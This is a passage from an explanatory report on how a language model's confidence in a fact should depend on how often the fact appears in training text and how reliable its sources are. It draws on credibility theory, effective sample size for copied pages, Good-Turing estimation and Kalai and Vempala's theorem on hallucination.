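In the credibility formula, k = W/B, the variance within groups divided by the variance between them. For birthplaces, W measures how much mentions of one person's birthplace differ, and B measures how much birthplaces differ between people. Reliable sources rarely disagree about where someone was born, but people come from many different towns, so W is much smaller than B and k is close to zero. With 20 equally likely towns and pages that are right 98% of the time, k is about 0.04. A single mention of Leeds then gives a 98% chance that Leeds is right and a 96% chance that another independent page will agree.

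But a reader who has seen only one page about the painter can't learn from it how well sources on birthplaces agree, and has to learn that from pages about other people. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) studied this kind of learning with the Dirichlet model in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*. They begin with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that each contains only black or only white ones. A single black marble from a new bag then suggests that the whole bag is black. Their model estimated α, the same quantity as k, from the earlier bags. After 20 uniform bags, one marble from a new bag was almost as informative as 20 marbles.

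The same model needed far more observations when a characteristic varied within groups. Kemp and colleagues gave it data on 20 imaginary tribes with obesity rates between 10% and 40%. It then took many observations of a new tribe for the model to predict that most of its members were obese. When all members of each tribe had the same skin colour, one member was enough to predict the colour of the rest. People reason similarly. In an earlier experiment by Richard Nisbett and colleagues, participants who imagined meeting one brown, obese islander concluded that most of the tribe was brown, but gave a much lower estimate for obesity.

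The right k therefore depends on the kind of question. It is small for birthplaces and larger for questions like how many people died in a medieval battle, since chroniclers often disagree. If pages about well-known people nearly always agree on a birthplace, a reader has good reason to trust a single page about an obscure person's birthplace, provided such pages are equally reliable.

### Why one mention may not be enough for a model

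Unlike an ideal reader, a language model may be unable to recall a fact from its training data, however reliable the source. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text, repeated each between 1 and 256 times, and trained small models on the result. The models rarely learned facts repeated eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% at about 10 exposures to 80% at about 100.

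This gives k a second meaning, the number of exposures at which a model recalls half of the facts. The curve n/(n + 32) rises from 20% to 80% between 8 and 128 exposures, close to the measured rise but somewhat more gradual. A k of 32 is roughly 700 times the 0.04 that follows from reliable sources, and it has a different cause. When Lu and Zhang repeated the training with 4-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic, the models needed about 1.5 times as many exposures for the same recall. Because the evidence in the text was identical, this raised the k set by learning by half without changing the k set by source reliability.

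*Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models that price insurance. It treats the fall in a model's error with more data as a credibility curve, and notes that how fast the error falls can depend on the type of model, the task and the measure of error. A k set by learning depends on the model being trained as well as the data, unlike an insurer's k, which depends only on the claims.

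### A target for confidence

A model's confidence has to take account of both the reliability of its sources and its chance of having learned the fact. The following target combines them. It is this report's own construction, not a published standard:

confidence = r(n) × q + (1 − r(n)) × m

Here n is the number of exposures to the fact and r(n) is the chance that the model recalls it after n exposures. The reliability of the sources, q, is the chance that a recalled answer is right. When the model doesn't recall the fact, it falls back on a guess, which is right with probability m. If r = 0.3, q = 0.98 and m = 0.05, then

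confidence = 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.33

With no exposures, r is zero and confidence equals m. With very many, r approaches one and confidence approaches q, so a model shouldn't become more certain than its sources justify. If the sources were always right and r(n) were n/(n + k), the target would become (n + km)/(n + k), the formula for mentions that all agree. This would be the insurer's formula, but with a k that measures how quickly the model learns.

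The next table applies the target to the painter's birthplace, with r(n) = n/(n + 32). The ideal reader in the second column remembers everything and treats each page as an independent source that is right 98% of the time.

| Mentions, all naming Leeds | Ideal reader's confidence | Model's chance of recall | Target for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
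| 10 | above 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 100 | above 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The difference is largest for subjects with one to ten mentions. The training text contains ample evidence about them, but the model has probably not learned it.

Educational software has long used an equation of the same form to estimate what students know. Van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, analyses a method that Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1995. It supposes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't. A student who knows it can still slip, and one who doesn't can guess correctly:

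chance of a correct answer = P(known) × (1 − P(slip)) + (1 − P(known)) × P(guess)

P(known) corresponds to r, 1 − P(slip) to q, and P(guess) to m. The method assumes that a student who lacks the skill has the same chance t of learning it at every opportunity. A student who starts without the skill therefore has a 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ chance of knowing it after n opportunities. For large n, this approaches one much faster than n/(n + k) does. Van de Sande cites a study of physics students in which a power law, which rises more slowly, fitted their learning better. The target doesn't specify the shape of r(n), which only measurements on language models can determine.

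Van de Sande also explains that different combinations of guessing and initial knowledge can produce exactly the same average results. For example, with q = 0.98, an accuracy of 33% could come from 30% recall and guesses that are right 5% of the time, or from 17% recall and guesses that are right 20% of the time. Researchers therefore can't tell how much a model recalls from its accuracy at a given number of mentions unless they also measure how well it guesses.

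The target simplifies in two ways that matter for rare subjects. It treats q as constant, although ten independent pages that agree are more reliable than one. It also divides answers into recall and guesses, but a model may confuse the painter with a better-known person of the same name. The formula counts such an answer as a failed recall, but the model's probabilities could make it look like a successful one.

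### Recall, guesses and uninformative confidence

The 33% in the example is correct on average over many facts with the same number of exposures. The model recalls 30% of these facts and gets 98% of those right, and it guesses at the other 70% and gets 5% right. A model that can tell recall from guessing should report 98% confidence when it recalls a fact and 5% when it guesses, instead of 33% for both.

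Both ways of reporting are perfectly calibrated, but they aren't equally useful. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, split what remains of the Brier score after the calibration error, or calibration loss, into two parts. Grouping loss is the cost of giving the same confidence to answers with different chances of being right. The rest is irreducible, because even an answer with a 98% chance is sometimes wrong. In this example the parts are as follows:

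| Confidence reported | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% for every answer | 0 | 0.182 | 0.039 | 0.221 |
| 98% for recall, 5% for guesses | 0 | 0 | 0.039 | 0.039 |

More than four fifths of the first score is grouping loss, which a calibration test would miss entirely.

A confidence based only on the number of mentions has this weakness even if r, q and m are exactly right, because it depends on the question and not on the answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated the general case with 100,000 imaginary questions of random difficulty. They drew ten answers to each question and set the confidence in each answer equal to the chance of a right answer to that question. ECE was 0.01, nearly perfect. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly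 chosen wrong one, was 0.83 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), which many researchers would consider good. Yet right and wrong answers to the same question always got the same confidence. Most of the ten real methods they tested on eleven language models also had trouble distinguishing answers with different meanings.

It isn't clear how well models can tell recall from guessing. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence models state before and after answering. In mathematics, answering first helped a great deal. The AUROC of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.50 to 0.79. For factual recall, the improvement was modest, which could mean either that a model can already tell before answering whether it holds a fact, or that it can't tell very well even afterwards.

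If the ability is imperfect, the number of mentions still matters. Suppose some signal, such as a high answer probability, appears in 90% of recalled answers but also in 20% of guesses. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an answer with the signal is a recalled one, and the target formula then uses that chance in place of r(n). With the same q, m and recall curve as before, the results are:

| Exposures | Chance of recall | Confidence with the signal | Confidence without it |
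|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 16% | 5% |
| about 14 | 0.30 | 66% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.76 | 92% | 31% |

The same signal should produce 92% confidence for a fact with 100 exposures but only 16% for a fact with one, because nearly all answers about the rarer fact are guesses, and a fifth of guesses also have the signal. A model that gave both answers the same confidence would be overconfident about rare facts, underconfident about common ones, or both. Coverage is therefore most useful as a starting estimate that the model can correct with evidence about the particular answer.

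### Probability and the weight of evidence

Two people can both give a probability of one half that a coin will land heads. One knows nothing about the coin and regards every possible bias as equally likely, while the other has tossed it a thousand times and seen 500 heads. The economist John Maynard Keynes discussed this difference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), using one urn known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls and another in which the proportions are unknown. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for both, but the argument for the first urn has more *weight* because it rests on more relevant evidence. Keynes described probability as measuring the difference between favourable and unfavourable evidence, and weight as measuring their sum. He stressed that an argument of greater weight isn't more likely to be right.

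In the beta-binomial model, weight corresponds to n + k, the total of real and imaginary observations. The larger it is, the less the next observation changes the probability. With k = 2, one more head moves the first person's probability from 0.50 to 0.67 and the second person's from 0.50 to 0.5005.

The number of mentions of a subject measures weight in this sense, so it can't determine confidence on its own. More evidence can lower confidence. A reader might be 95% sure that the mayor of a Portuguese village grew up speaking Portuguese, because most such mayors did. After reading that this one spent her childhood in Kyiv, the reader has more evidence and should be less sure. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* reports that some philosophers have questioned Keynes's view that all relevant evidence adds weight. One possible difficulty is evidence that discredits other evidence.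 A page showing that two painters shared a name is relevant, but it leaves the reader with fewer pages to rely on.

Keynes doubted that weight had much practical significance. He did suggest that someone who knows little and can learn more should often do so before acting, though he saw no clear principle for when to stop. A model that can search the web faces this choice in practice. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to each of two parishes as the site of a chapel. One reliable page will probably settle the question if the model has no information, but a forty-first page will change very little if it has already learned from forty that are evenly divided. The model should state 50% in both cases, but a search is much more likely to help in the first.

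## What to count as data, and which wider group to fall back on

An insurer can get n from its records, because every policy lists the drivers or workers it covers. For a language model, someone has to decide what to count. Suppose 2,000 pages of training text name a Hungarian chemist. Sixty of them also name Szeged, where she was born, but most do so because she taught at its university. Only 12 pages give it as her birthplace. They use three wordings, and the fact in all 12 comes from the same obituary.

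Any of these numbers could be the n for a question about her birthplace. With k = 32, which roughly matched the learning curve of Lu and Zhang's small models, n/(n + k) is 0.98 for 2,000 pages, 0.65 for 60 and 0.27 for 12. Only the count of 12 is suitable for that k, because Lu and Zhang counted repetitions of text that stated the facts. A k estimated with one kind of count doesn't carry over to another.

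### Mentions of the subject and mentions of the fact

Pages that name the subject are the easiest to count, but they may contain little about the fact in question. A footballer can have a million mentions, almost none about his mother's job. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) counts how often a subject occurs, then what share of those occurrences concern a given relation, such as birthplace. For the chemist, that share is 12 in 2,000.

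Counting the documents that name both the subject and the answer is a better measure, but it includes pages about the chemist's job in Szeged and misses any page that gives only her married name. It is least reliable for common answers, since a long document about anyone may well contain "London" or "1950" by chance. A count for each fact is still useful. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the approximate frequency of a fact strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, in every language tested and from early in training.

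### The direction of the question

"Who is Diego Maradona's brother?" and "Who is Raul Maradona's brother?" concern the same fact, but a model may handle one much better than the other. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this with relations that hold in both directions, such as marriage. The researchers took pairs of names from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and counted how often each name appeared in Dolma, the open training text of the OLMo models. They then asked OLMo2-32B whether each fact was true, once with each name first. To allow for different spellings and nicknames, they tried up to 36 versions of each question and counted the fact as recognized if the model answered "yes" to any of them.

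The table shows the share of facts the model recognised when one name occurred at least 100,000 times and the other at most 1,000 times.

| Relation | Frequent name first | Rare name first |
|---|---|---|
| Spouses | 71% | 45% |
| Siblings | 79% | 68% |
| Twin towns | 18% | 11% |
| Shared borders | 15% | 14% |

The difference for borders was not significant. For siblings, the gap shrank from 11 points to 5 when the rarer name occurred 1,000 to 10,000 times, and to less than one point when it occurred more than 10,000 times. When both names were frequent, order made no significant difference for any relation.

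He and colleagues suggest that writers usually put the better-known person first in a sentence, so a model trained to predict text from left to right more often has to predict the obscure name from the famous one than the reverse. This is plausible, but they counted how often each name appears, not how often sentences use each order. They also scored only true statements, so a famous name at the start may just make the model more likely to answer yes. If their explanation is right, a question that starts from the obscure person needs its own, smaller n. An ideal reader would need only one count, because "Raul is Diego's brother" is equally good evidence whichever brother the question starts from.

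### Different wordings

Repeating one sentence twelve times also has a different effect from stating the same fact in twelve ways. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) isolated this effect with tiny models and artificial text. Each of the 100 facts was a pair of tokens, and each of the ten templates was a pattern of other tokens with two gaps for the pair. They put each fact in one to nine of the templates and kept its total number of appearances about the same.

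All the models eventually learned to complete facts in the templates where they had seen them. In two of the three designs, models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates failed to complete it in the others, however long they trained. In the third design, the gaps were always in the same places, and low variety did much less harm. Variety also slowed learning. Intermediate variety was best after 3,000 training steps, and high variety had recovered by 16,000.

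Real text gives a less tidy picture. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, cite an earlier experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which paraphrasing raised the recall of invented biographies from 9.7% to 96.6%. They themselves used 36 scientific papers, legal opinions and medical case reports that were too recent for OLMo-2 to have seen. They gave the model equal amounts of text about these documents in four forms, then asked multiple-choice questions about facts that the documents state and facts that they only imply. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in the version closest to ordinary pretraining:

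| Additional training text | Stated facts | Implied facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases, and versions as blog posts, textbook chapters and questions with answers | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Only the blog, textbook and question versions | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The blog, textbook and question versions contained the tested phrases less often than the originals, so counting explicit statements would have ranked these forms of training in the wrong order. But in one of Lee and colleagues' tests, which measured the probability of the exact words missing from a sentence about a stated fact, training on those versions alone did worse than repeating the originals. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, gained little from those versions.

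Paraphrases helped mainly when each training step contained little other text. There, repeating the originals improved the model's performance on implied facts for only about 20 exposures and then made it worse, while paraphrases extended the improvement to about 40. How many repetitions a new wording is worth therefore depends on the size of the model, how it was trained and what people will ask it.

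### What page views and similar proxies leave out

Few researchers count anything in the training text itself, because most companies keep their training text secret and open text takes a lot of computation to search. Dolma, an open dataset, takes up 11 terabytes, and an ordinary search for 100 names took He and colleagues 20 hours on 64 processors. After they built a special index, the same search took 20 minutes.

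Researchers often estimate how much training text covers a subject from proxies, such as views of its Wikipedia page, links to that page from other articles or, for scientists, numbers of publications. According to He and colleagues, Wikidata and similar databases typically cover less than 10% of the training text. Page views measure how many people read about a subject rather than how much is written about it, so they jump when an actor dies even though the model's training text stays the same. Links from other articles leave out coverage in newspapers, forums and books. Publication counts can mislead about biographical facts, because a chemist with 300 papers is named in thousands of reference lists that don't mention where she was born.

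These proxies can probably rank subjects roughly from famous to obscure. But the credibility formula needs more than a ranking, because doubling n changes Z by a definite amount. Twice as many page views may not mean twice as many statements of a fact.

### Copies and effective sample size

The 12 pages that copied the chemist's birthplace from one obituary gave the model 12 opportunities to learn it, but together they are little better evidence of where she was born than the obituary alone. The target for confidence is r(n)q + (1 − r(n))m, where r is the chance of recall and q is the reliability of what the model recalls. Copies can raise r but barely raise q, so r and q need separate counts.

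Copying is common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. This is a low estimate because their sample, about 28% of the collection, left out many of the matching articles. Most copies came from news agencies, syndication or newspapers with the same owner.

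Statisticians handle such repetition by calculating an *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. Suppose n reports have errors with the same variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is nv + n(n − 1)ρv, so the variance of their average is

v × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

An average of independent reports would have variance v divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives

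effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 copies with ρ = 0.9, the effective number is 1,000/900.1, or about 1.1. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Correlation ρ | 10 reports | 1,000 reports | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With k = 2, a thousand independent pages would get a weight of 0.998, but a thousand copies with a correlation of ρ = 0.9 get only 0.36. Even a correlation of 0.1, which might come from writers using the same few reference books, makes a thousand pages count as no more than ten independent ones.

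Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit this result to Clemen and Winkler, who derived it for normally distributed errors. It is only approximate for yes-or-no reports. Shao and colleagues calculated the exact value of three agreeing reports from one source, each with a 65% chance of being right. At a correlation of 0.3, the three are worth 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88. At 0.6, they are worth 1.27, while the formula gives 1.36.

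Counting each source only once is simpler, but it can discard good evidence. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources and told them to count only the earliest report from each. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly. When reports from the same source were independent, following it moved the models' answers further from the correct probabilities, because they ignored four useful reports.

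Finding ρ for real web pages is harder. The text-matching method that Metales and colleagues used recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. Checking for new names and numbers caught 81% to 91% of the reworded articles, depending on the model that wrote them. But the same check caught only 17% of the pairs of articles that journalists had written from the same source. Developers who remove duplicate pages before training will have similar trouble with rewrites, and any value of ρ for ordinary web text is partly a guess.

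Models often fail to discount copies even when told about them. Metales and colleagues showed several models false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small Meta model, accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reprints. Microsoft's phi4 went from 21% to 90%. A note that the reports were all reprints of one agency story made no significant difference to either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims with the note, but it also rejected all the true ones, so it was treating the note as a warning instead of counting sources. These tests concern text in a prompt. In pretraining, the penalty for poor predictions adds up over every copy, and nothing in it gives a claim less weight when the pages repeating it share an origin.

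### Widely repeated falsehoods

Copying does the most damage when the original is wrong. Suppose 100 pages give the same false birthplace, which had a prior probability of 5%. With k = 2, the formula for mentions that all agree gives that birthplace a probability of 98%. Treating the pages as copies with ρ = 0.9 lowers this to 39%, about what a single page would justify.

Without such a correction, the more frequent answer tends to win. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that appeared with both right and wrong solutions. When the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule and were as common as the right ones, the models gave the right ones about half the probability in nearly every design. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs,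 and at 80% it did so in 90%. Random errors did slightly worse than consistent ones. When they were as common as right solutions, the largest of the main models gave the right solutions 59% of the probability. A popular myth is more like a consistent error than a random one, because everyone who repeats it gives the same wrong answer.

Models that have already learned a fact are somewhat resistant to false statements about it. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the training of four Qwen2.5 models on true and false statements about 52 well-established facts. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to between 27% and 33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. The share of answers that matched neither version stayed at roughly 25% to 35%. This suggests that contradictory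 text mostly moved the models from one answer to the other without making them less confident, though the study didn't measure confidence directly.

A false page can also contain several claims, and a model may learn only some of them. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police reported legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged over deliberately lit fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a Qwen3.5 model on such posts and asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. It asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. The models repeated the arson story even when they no longer gave the false number. For these posts, n must therefore be counted separately for each claim, and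 correcting only the number may leave the story in place.

### Facts that follow from a rule

The sum 4,718 + 2,964 may never have appeared in a model's training text. Its n would then be zero, but a model that has learned to add should still be confident that the answer is 7,682. Krestnikov also trained models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters only on correct solutions. On arithmetic problems that were not in the training text, the models gave the correct solution 96% to 99% of the probability shared between it and about 17 typical errors. This comparison leaves out every other possible answer, so it overstates how often the models would get the problems right, but it shows that they had learned more than a list of sums.

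For a sum, the fallback is the model's accuracy on other sums of the same length. This is high, as with the number of legs on an unknown beetle, and may be close to 100%. Many other facts follow at least partly from what a model has already learned. If the chemist published a paper in 1950, she wasn't born in 1960, whether or not that is written on any page. The gains on implied facts in the experiment by Lee and colleagues are of this kind, and counting the pages that state a fact would miss them.

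A rule, such as guessing birthplace from surname, can also make a model too confident. A Hungarian surname is some evidence of a Hungarian birthplace, but many people with such names come from Romania, Slovakia or the United States. How confident the model should be about someone's birthplace therefore depends on which people it compares that person with.

### Chemists, Hungarians or everyone

Suppose the model has learned nothing about the chemist's birthplace and guesses Budapest. Suppose also, for illustration, that 20% of Hungarians, 0.5% of the world's chemists and 0.02% of all people were born there. She belongs to all three groups, so any of these rates could be the fallback m. Calibration doesn't determine which one to use, because each rate is perfectly calibrated over its own group.

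Philosophers call the problem of choosing a wider group the *reference-class problem*. A person belongs to many classes, and the probability of a fact about her depends on which class is used. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But narrow classes have few members. If the model knows the birthplaces of only ten Hungarian chemists, and five of them were born in Budapest, the true share could easily be 30% or 70%. The best class also depends on the question. For a Hungarian chemist, other Hungarians are a good guide to her birthplace and native language, but other chemists are a better guide to whether she had a doctorate.

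*Hierarchical credibility* avoids choosing a single class by applying the formula at several levels:

group estimate = Z₁ × group's own rate + (1 − Z₁) × rate in the wider group

individual estimate = Z₂ × individual's own data + (1 − Z₂) × group estimate

If the share born in Budapest has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across Hungarian professions, k is about 10. The ten Hungarian chemists then get a weight of one half, and the group estimate is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35%. This is the fallback when the model has no other information about a Hungarian chemist.

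For an ideal reader, the fallback soon matters little. With k = 0.1, one page that names Budapest raises the probability from a fallback of 35% to 94%, or from a fallback of 0.5% to 91%. A model with a single exposure to the fact has only about a 3% chance of recalling it, if r(n) = n/(n + 32), so its answer is nearly always a guess. Its target confidence is 37% with the 35% fallback and 3% with the 0.5% fallback. The choice of wider group therefore matters most for the subjects with the least coverage.

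Insurers of driverless cars have a similar problem when a service opens in a new city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) uses data on 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four American metropolitan areas, and gives the cities' own records credibility weights between 0.12 and 0.46. Ordinary hierarchical credibility would pull every city's estimate towards the same average, but downtown Phoenix may have more in common with downtown Austin than with its own suburbs. Jang therefore trained a network to measure how similar places are in their roads, population and accident history, and let similar cities influence each other more. Pooling the cities predicted crashes much better than treating each one separately. It is unclear whether the learned similarity helped, because Jang calculates that detecting an advantage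 would take about twelve cities. A language model probably does something comparable when it guesses from people whose descriptions resemble the chemist's, although nobody chooses the group or sets the weights.

### The same data with a different weight

The weight given to a body of data depends partly on what the data is weighed against. Gary Venter, in an older overview also called *Credibility*, therefore warns that it is misleading to speak of the data's credibility as if it were a fixed quantity, as actuaries sometimes do. For example, the record of the ten Hungarian chemists could be combined with the average for Hungarians, as above, or with the average for chemists of all nationalities. For the second case, suppose that 100 countries have equally many chemists, and that half of Hungary's chemists but none of the other countries' come from Budapest. Countries then differ so much that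 k is only about 1.

| Wider group | Its share born in Budapest | k | Weight of the ten chemists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarians | 20% | 10 | 0.50 | 35% |
| Chemists worldwide | 0.5% | 1 | 0.91 | 45% |

The same ten birthplaces get nearly twice the weight in the second case, because the average for the world's chemists is a much worse guide to where a Hungarian was born. Similarly, if a developer improves a model's guesses about obscure Hungarians, a few pages about one of them should count for less than before, even though the pages haven't changed.

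## Facts seen once or never in training

For a fact that never appeared in training, confidence should equal m, the chance that a guess is right. But m doesn't measure how often such facts come up. Nobody can count the facts missing from a training text, but the number that appear in it exactly once gives a good estimate of how much is missing. Alan Turing worked out how to make this estimate, and his wartime colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

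### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose a training text mentions birthdays 10,000 times, and 2,000 of these mentions are the only one for that person. The *monofact rate*, the share of all birthday mentions whose fact appears exactly once, is then 20%. This rate is also the Good-Turing estimate of the *missing mass*, the probability that the next fact drawn from the same source is one never seen before.

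To see why this works, take one of the 10,000 mentions out at random and treat it as the next one to arrive. It is new to the other 9,999 only if its fact appears nowhere else, which is true of 2,000 mentions in 10,000. If all the mentions are independent draws from one source, the one we took out is no different from the next one, so the next one also has about a 20% chance of being new. In symbols, a fact with probability p is missing from the first n − 1 mentions and then turns up with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all facts gives

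expected monofact rate after n mentions = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = expected missing mass after n − 1 mentions

The estimate needs no assumption about how common the different facts are. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives a bound on its error, taken from earlier work. With 10,000 mentions, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of being within about 6 percentage points of the truth, and with a million, within 0.6 points.

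The same method works for facts seen once. The mention we removed matches exactly one of the others if its fact appears twice in the full sample. Suppose 600 birthdays appear twice, making 1,200 mentions, and 200 famous birthdays account for the other 6,800.

| Times a birthday has appeared | Birthdays | Share of mentions so far | Chance that the next mention is of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | 0 | 20% |
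| 1 | 2,000 | 20% | 12% |
| 2 or more | 800 | 80% | 68% |

The 2,000 birthdays seen once make up 20% of the sample but only about 12% of later data, because many of them are rare facts that happened to turn up.

The monofact rate is a share of mentions, not of distinct facts. In this example, 2,000 of the 2,800 birthdays appear once, which is 71%, but the missing mass is 20%. The estimate also depends on the mentions being independent. If someone copied every page once, no birthday would appear exactly once and the monofact rate would fall to zero, although just as many birthdays would be missing. Developers remove many duplicates before training, but the rewritten copies they miss still make the estimate too low.

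### A total, and a way to divide it

Good-Turing gives the total probability of all unseen facts without dividing it among them. In credibility theory, the wider average does the dividing. Under the credibility formula for several candidate answers, a fact with no mentions gets the probability km/(n + k), where m is its share of the wider average. If possible facts vastly outnumber mentions, nearly all of the wider average belongs to unseen facts, and their total is

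k/(n + k) = 1 − Z

Setting k/(n + k) to 20% with n = 10,000 gives k = 2,500. The monofact rate is therefore another way to estimate k from data, as insurers do by comparing variances. The credibility formula and Good-Turing agree less well on facts seen once. The formula shrinks every count by a fifth, so one mention counts as 0.8. Good-Turing counts it as 0.6, because it divides 12% of the probability among the 2,000 facts seen once, which is 0.6 mentions each per 10,000. Text with a long tail often needs the counts of rare facts to shrink more than those of common ones, which a single constant can't do.

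The wider average then determines how the 20% is divided. An even split works for birthdays, but for birthplaces, Budapest should get a larger share than a village.

These are probabilities that a fact will come up in text, not that it is true. An obscure person's birthday is far less likely to be mentioned next than Einstein's, but it is just as true. The total still limits how confident a model should be on average. If people asked about birthdays as often as the text mentions them, 20% of their questions would be about birthdays the model had never seen. Even a model with a perfect memory would then be right only about 80% of the time if it answered everything, so an average confidence of 90% would be too high. People who use a model to look up obscure subjects probably ask about unseen facts more often than this.

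### Kalai and Vempala's theorem

Kalai and Vempala used the monofact rate to prove a lower limit on how often a pretrained model must produce falsehoods. In its simplest form, the theorem is

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3f/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

- The hallucination rate is the share of false statements in what the model writes without a prompt.
- Miscalibration, from 0 to 1, is the distance between the probabilities the model gives to statements and those of the source, after averaging the source's probabilities over statements that the model treats alike.
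- f is the number of true statements for each false but plausible one.
- δ is the chance that the bound fails, which anyone applying it can choose.
- n is the number of training documents, and the last term allows for error in the Good-Turing estimate.

With a monofact rate of 20%, a miscalibration of 3%, a million plausible falsehoods for every truth, 100 million documents and a δ of 1%, the last two terms total less than 0.1 percentage points. At least 16.9% of the model's statements must then be false.

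The theorem assumes an idealised world in which every training document is drawn independently from an unchanging source, contains at most one fact and never contains a falsehood. It also assumes that plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths. The most important assumption is *regularity*, which means that after training, every statement absent from the text is equally likely to be true and, on average, equally likely to come up. Kalai and Vempala also prove weaker versions in which some unseen statements can be more likely than others, by up to a fixed factor.

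The proof has three steps. First, the source gives unseen facts a total probability equal to the missing mass, which the monofact rate estimates. Second, a calibrated model must give unseen statements about the same total, because its total must match the source's over every group of statements to which it gives similar probabilities. If a group contains both seen and unseen statements, some probability can move from the unseen to the seen, but little does because the unseen ones are far more numerous. Third, nothing in the training text separates the true unseen statements from the false ones, so the model can't favour the true ones, and nearly all of the probability it gives to unseen statements goes to falsehoods.

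No general theorem can raise this limit by much, because a model can be almost perfectly calibrated and have a hallucination rate no higher than the monofact rate. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple program that does this. It memorises the training facts, spreads a probability equal to the monofact rate evenly over all unseen statements, and spreads the rest evenly over the seen ones. The program would be a very poor language model, because it would mention Einstein's birthday no more often than a stranger's.

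### Two meanings of calibration

Calibration in this theorem concerns how often a model generates each statement. Suppose a model gives each of five million unseen statements a probability of 1 in 25 million, for a total of 20%. It is calibrated on this group if the source also produces statements from the group 20% of the time. This can hold even if only 5,000 of the statements are true, each with a much higher probability in the source. In that case, 999 of every 1,000 statements the model generated from this group would be false.

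The theorem doesn't imply that models must be overconfident. A model can have a high hallucination rate and still have accurate confidence if it assigns the right low probability to each guess. For example, a model's guess at a stranger's birthday is almost certainly wrong, but a confidence of 0.3% in that guess is correct.

Better confidence figures need not bring more falsehoods, though confusing the two meanings can make it seem that they must. Kalai and Vempala take GPT-4's worse calibration after reinforcement learning as a sign that later training trades calibration for fewer hallucinations. As they note, however, OpenAI measured calibration on a multiple-choice test, which gives only indirect evidence about generated statements.

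### Which facts the theorem covers

The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which can't be derived from a rule. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday, and why. If half of such sentences appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should be expected to invent about half of those it writes. The theorem doesn't cover sums and inequalities, because a model can learn the rules for them.

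For facts that always appear many times in training, the monofact rate is near zero and the theorem does not imply that a model must make errors. National capitals are one example, and models rarely get them wrong. Few published articles and books should appear only once either, because their authors, publishers and libraries list them repeatedly, but invented references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the cause is limited capacity, because a model has to store many other things in the same parameters.

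Invented references show how weak the lower limit on the hallucination rate is. The limit holds even for a learner that remembers everything after one exposure, much like the ideal reader for whom k is close to zero. The small models that Lu and Zhang trained rarely learned facts repeated eight times or fewer. For a model like that, a fact seen five times is nearly as hard as one never seen, so its hallucination rate can be far above the monofact rate.

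### Experiments with film facts and biographies

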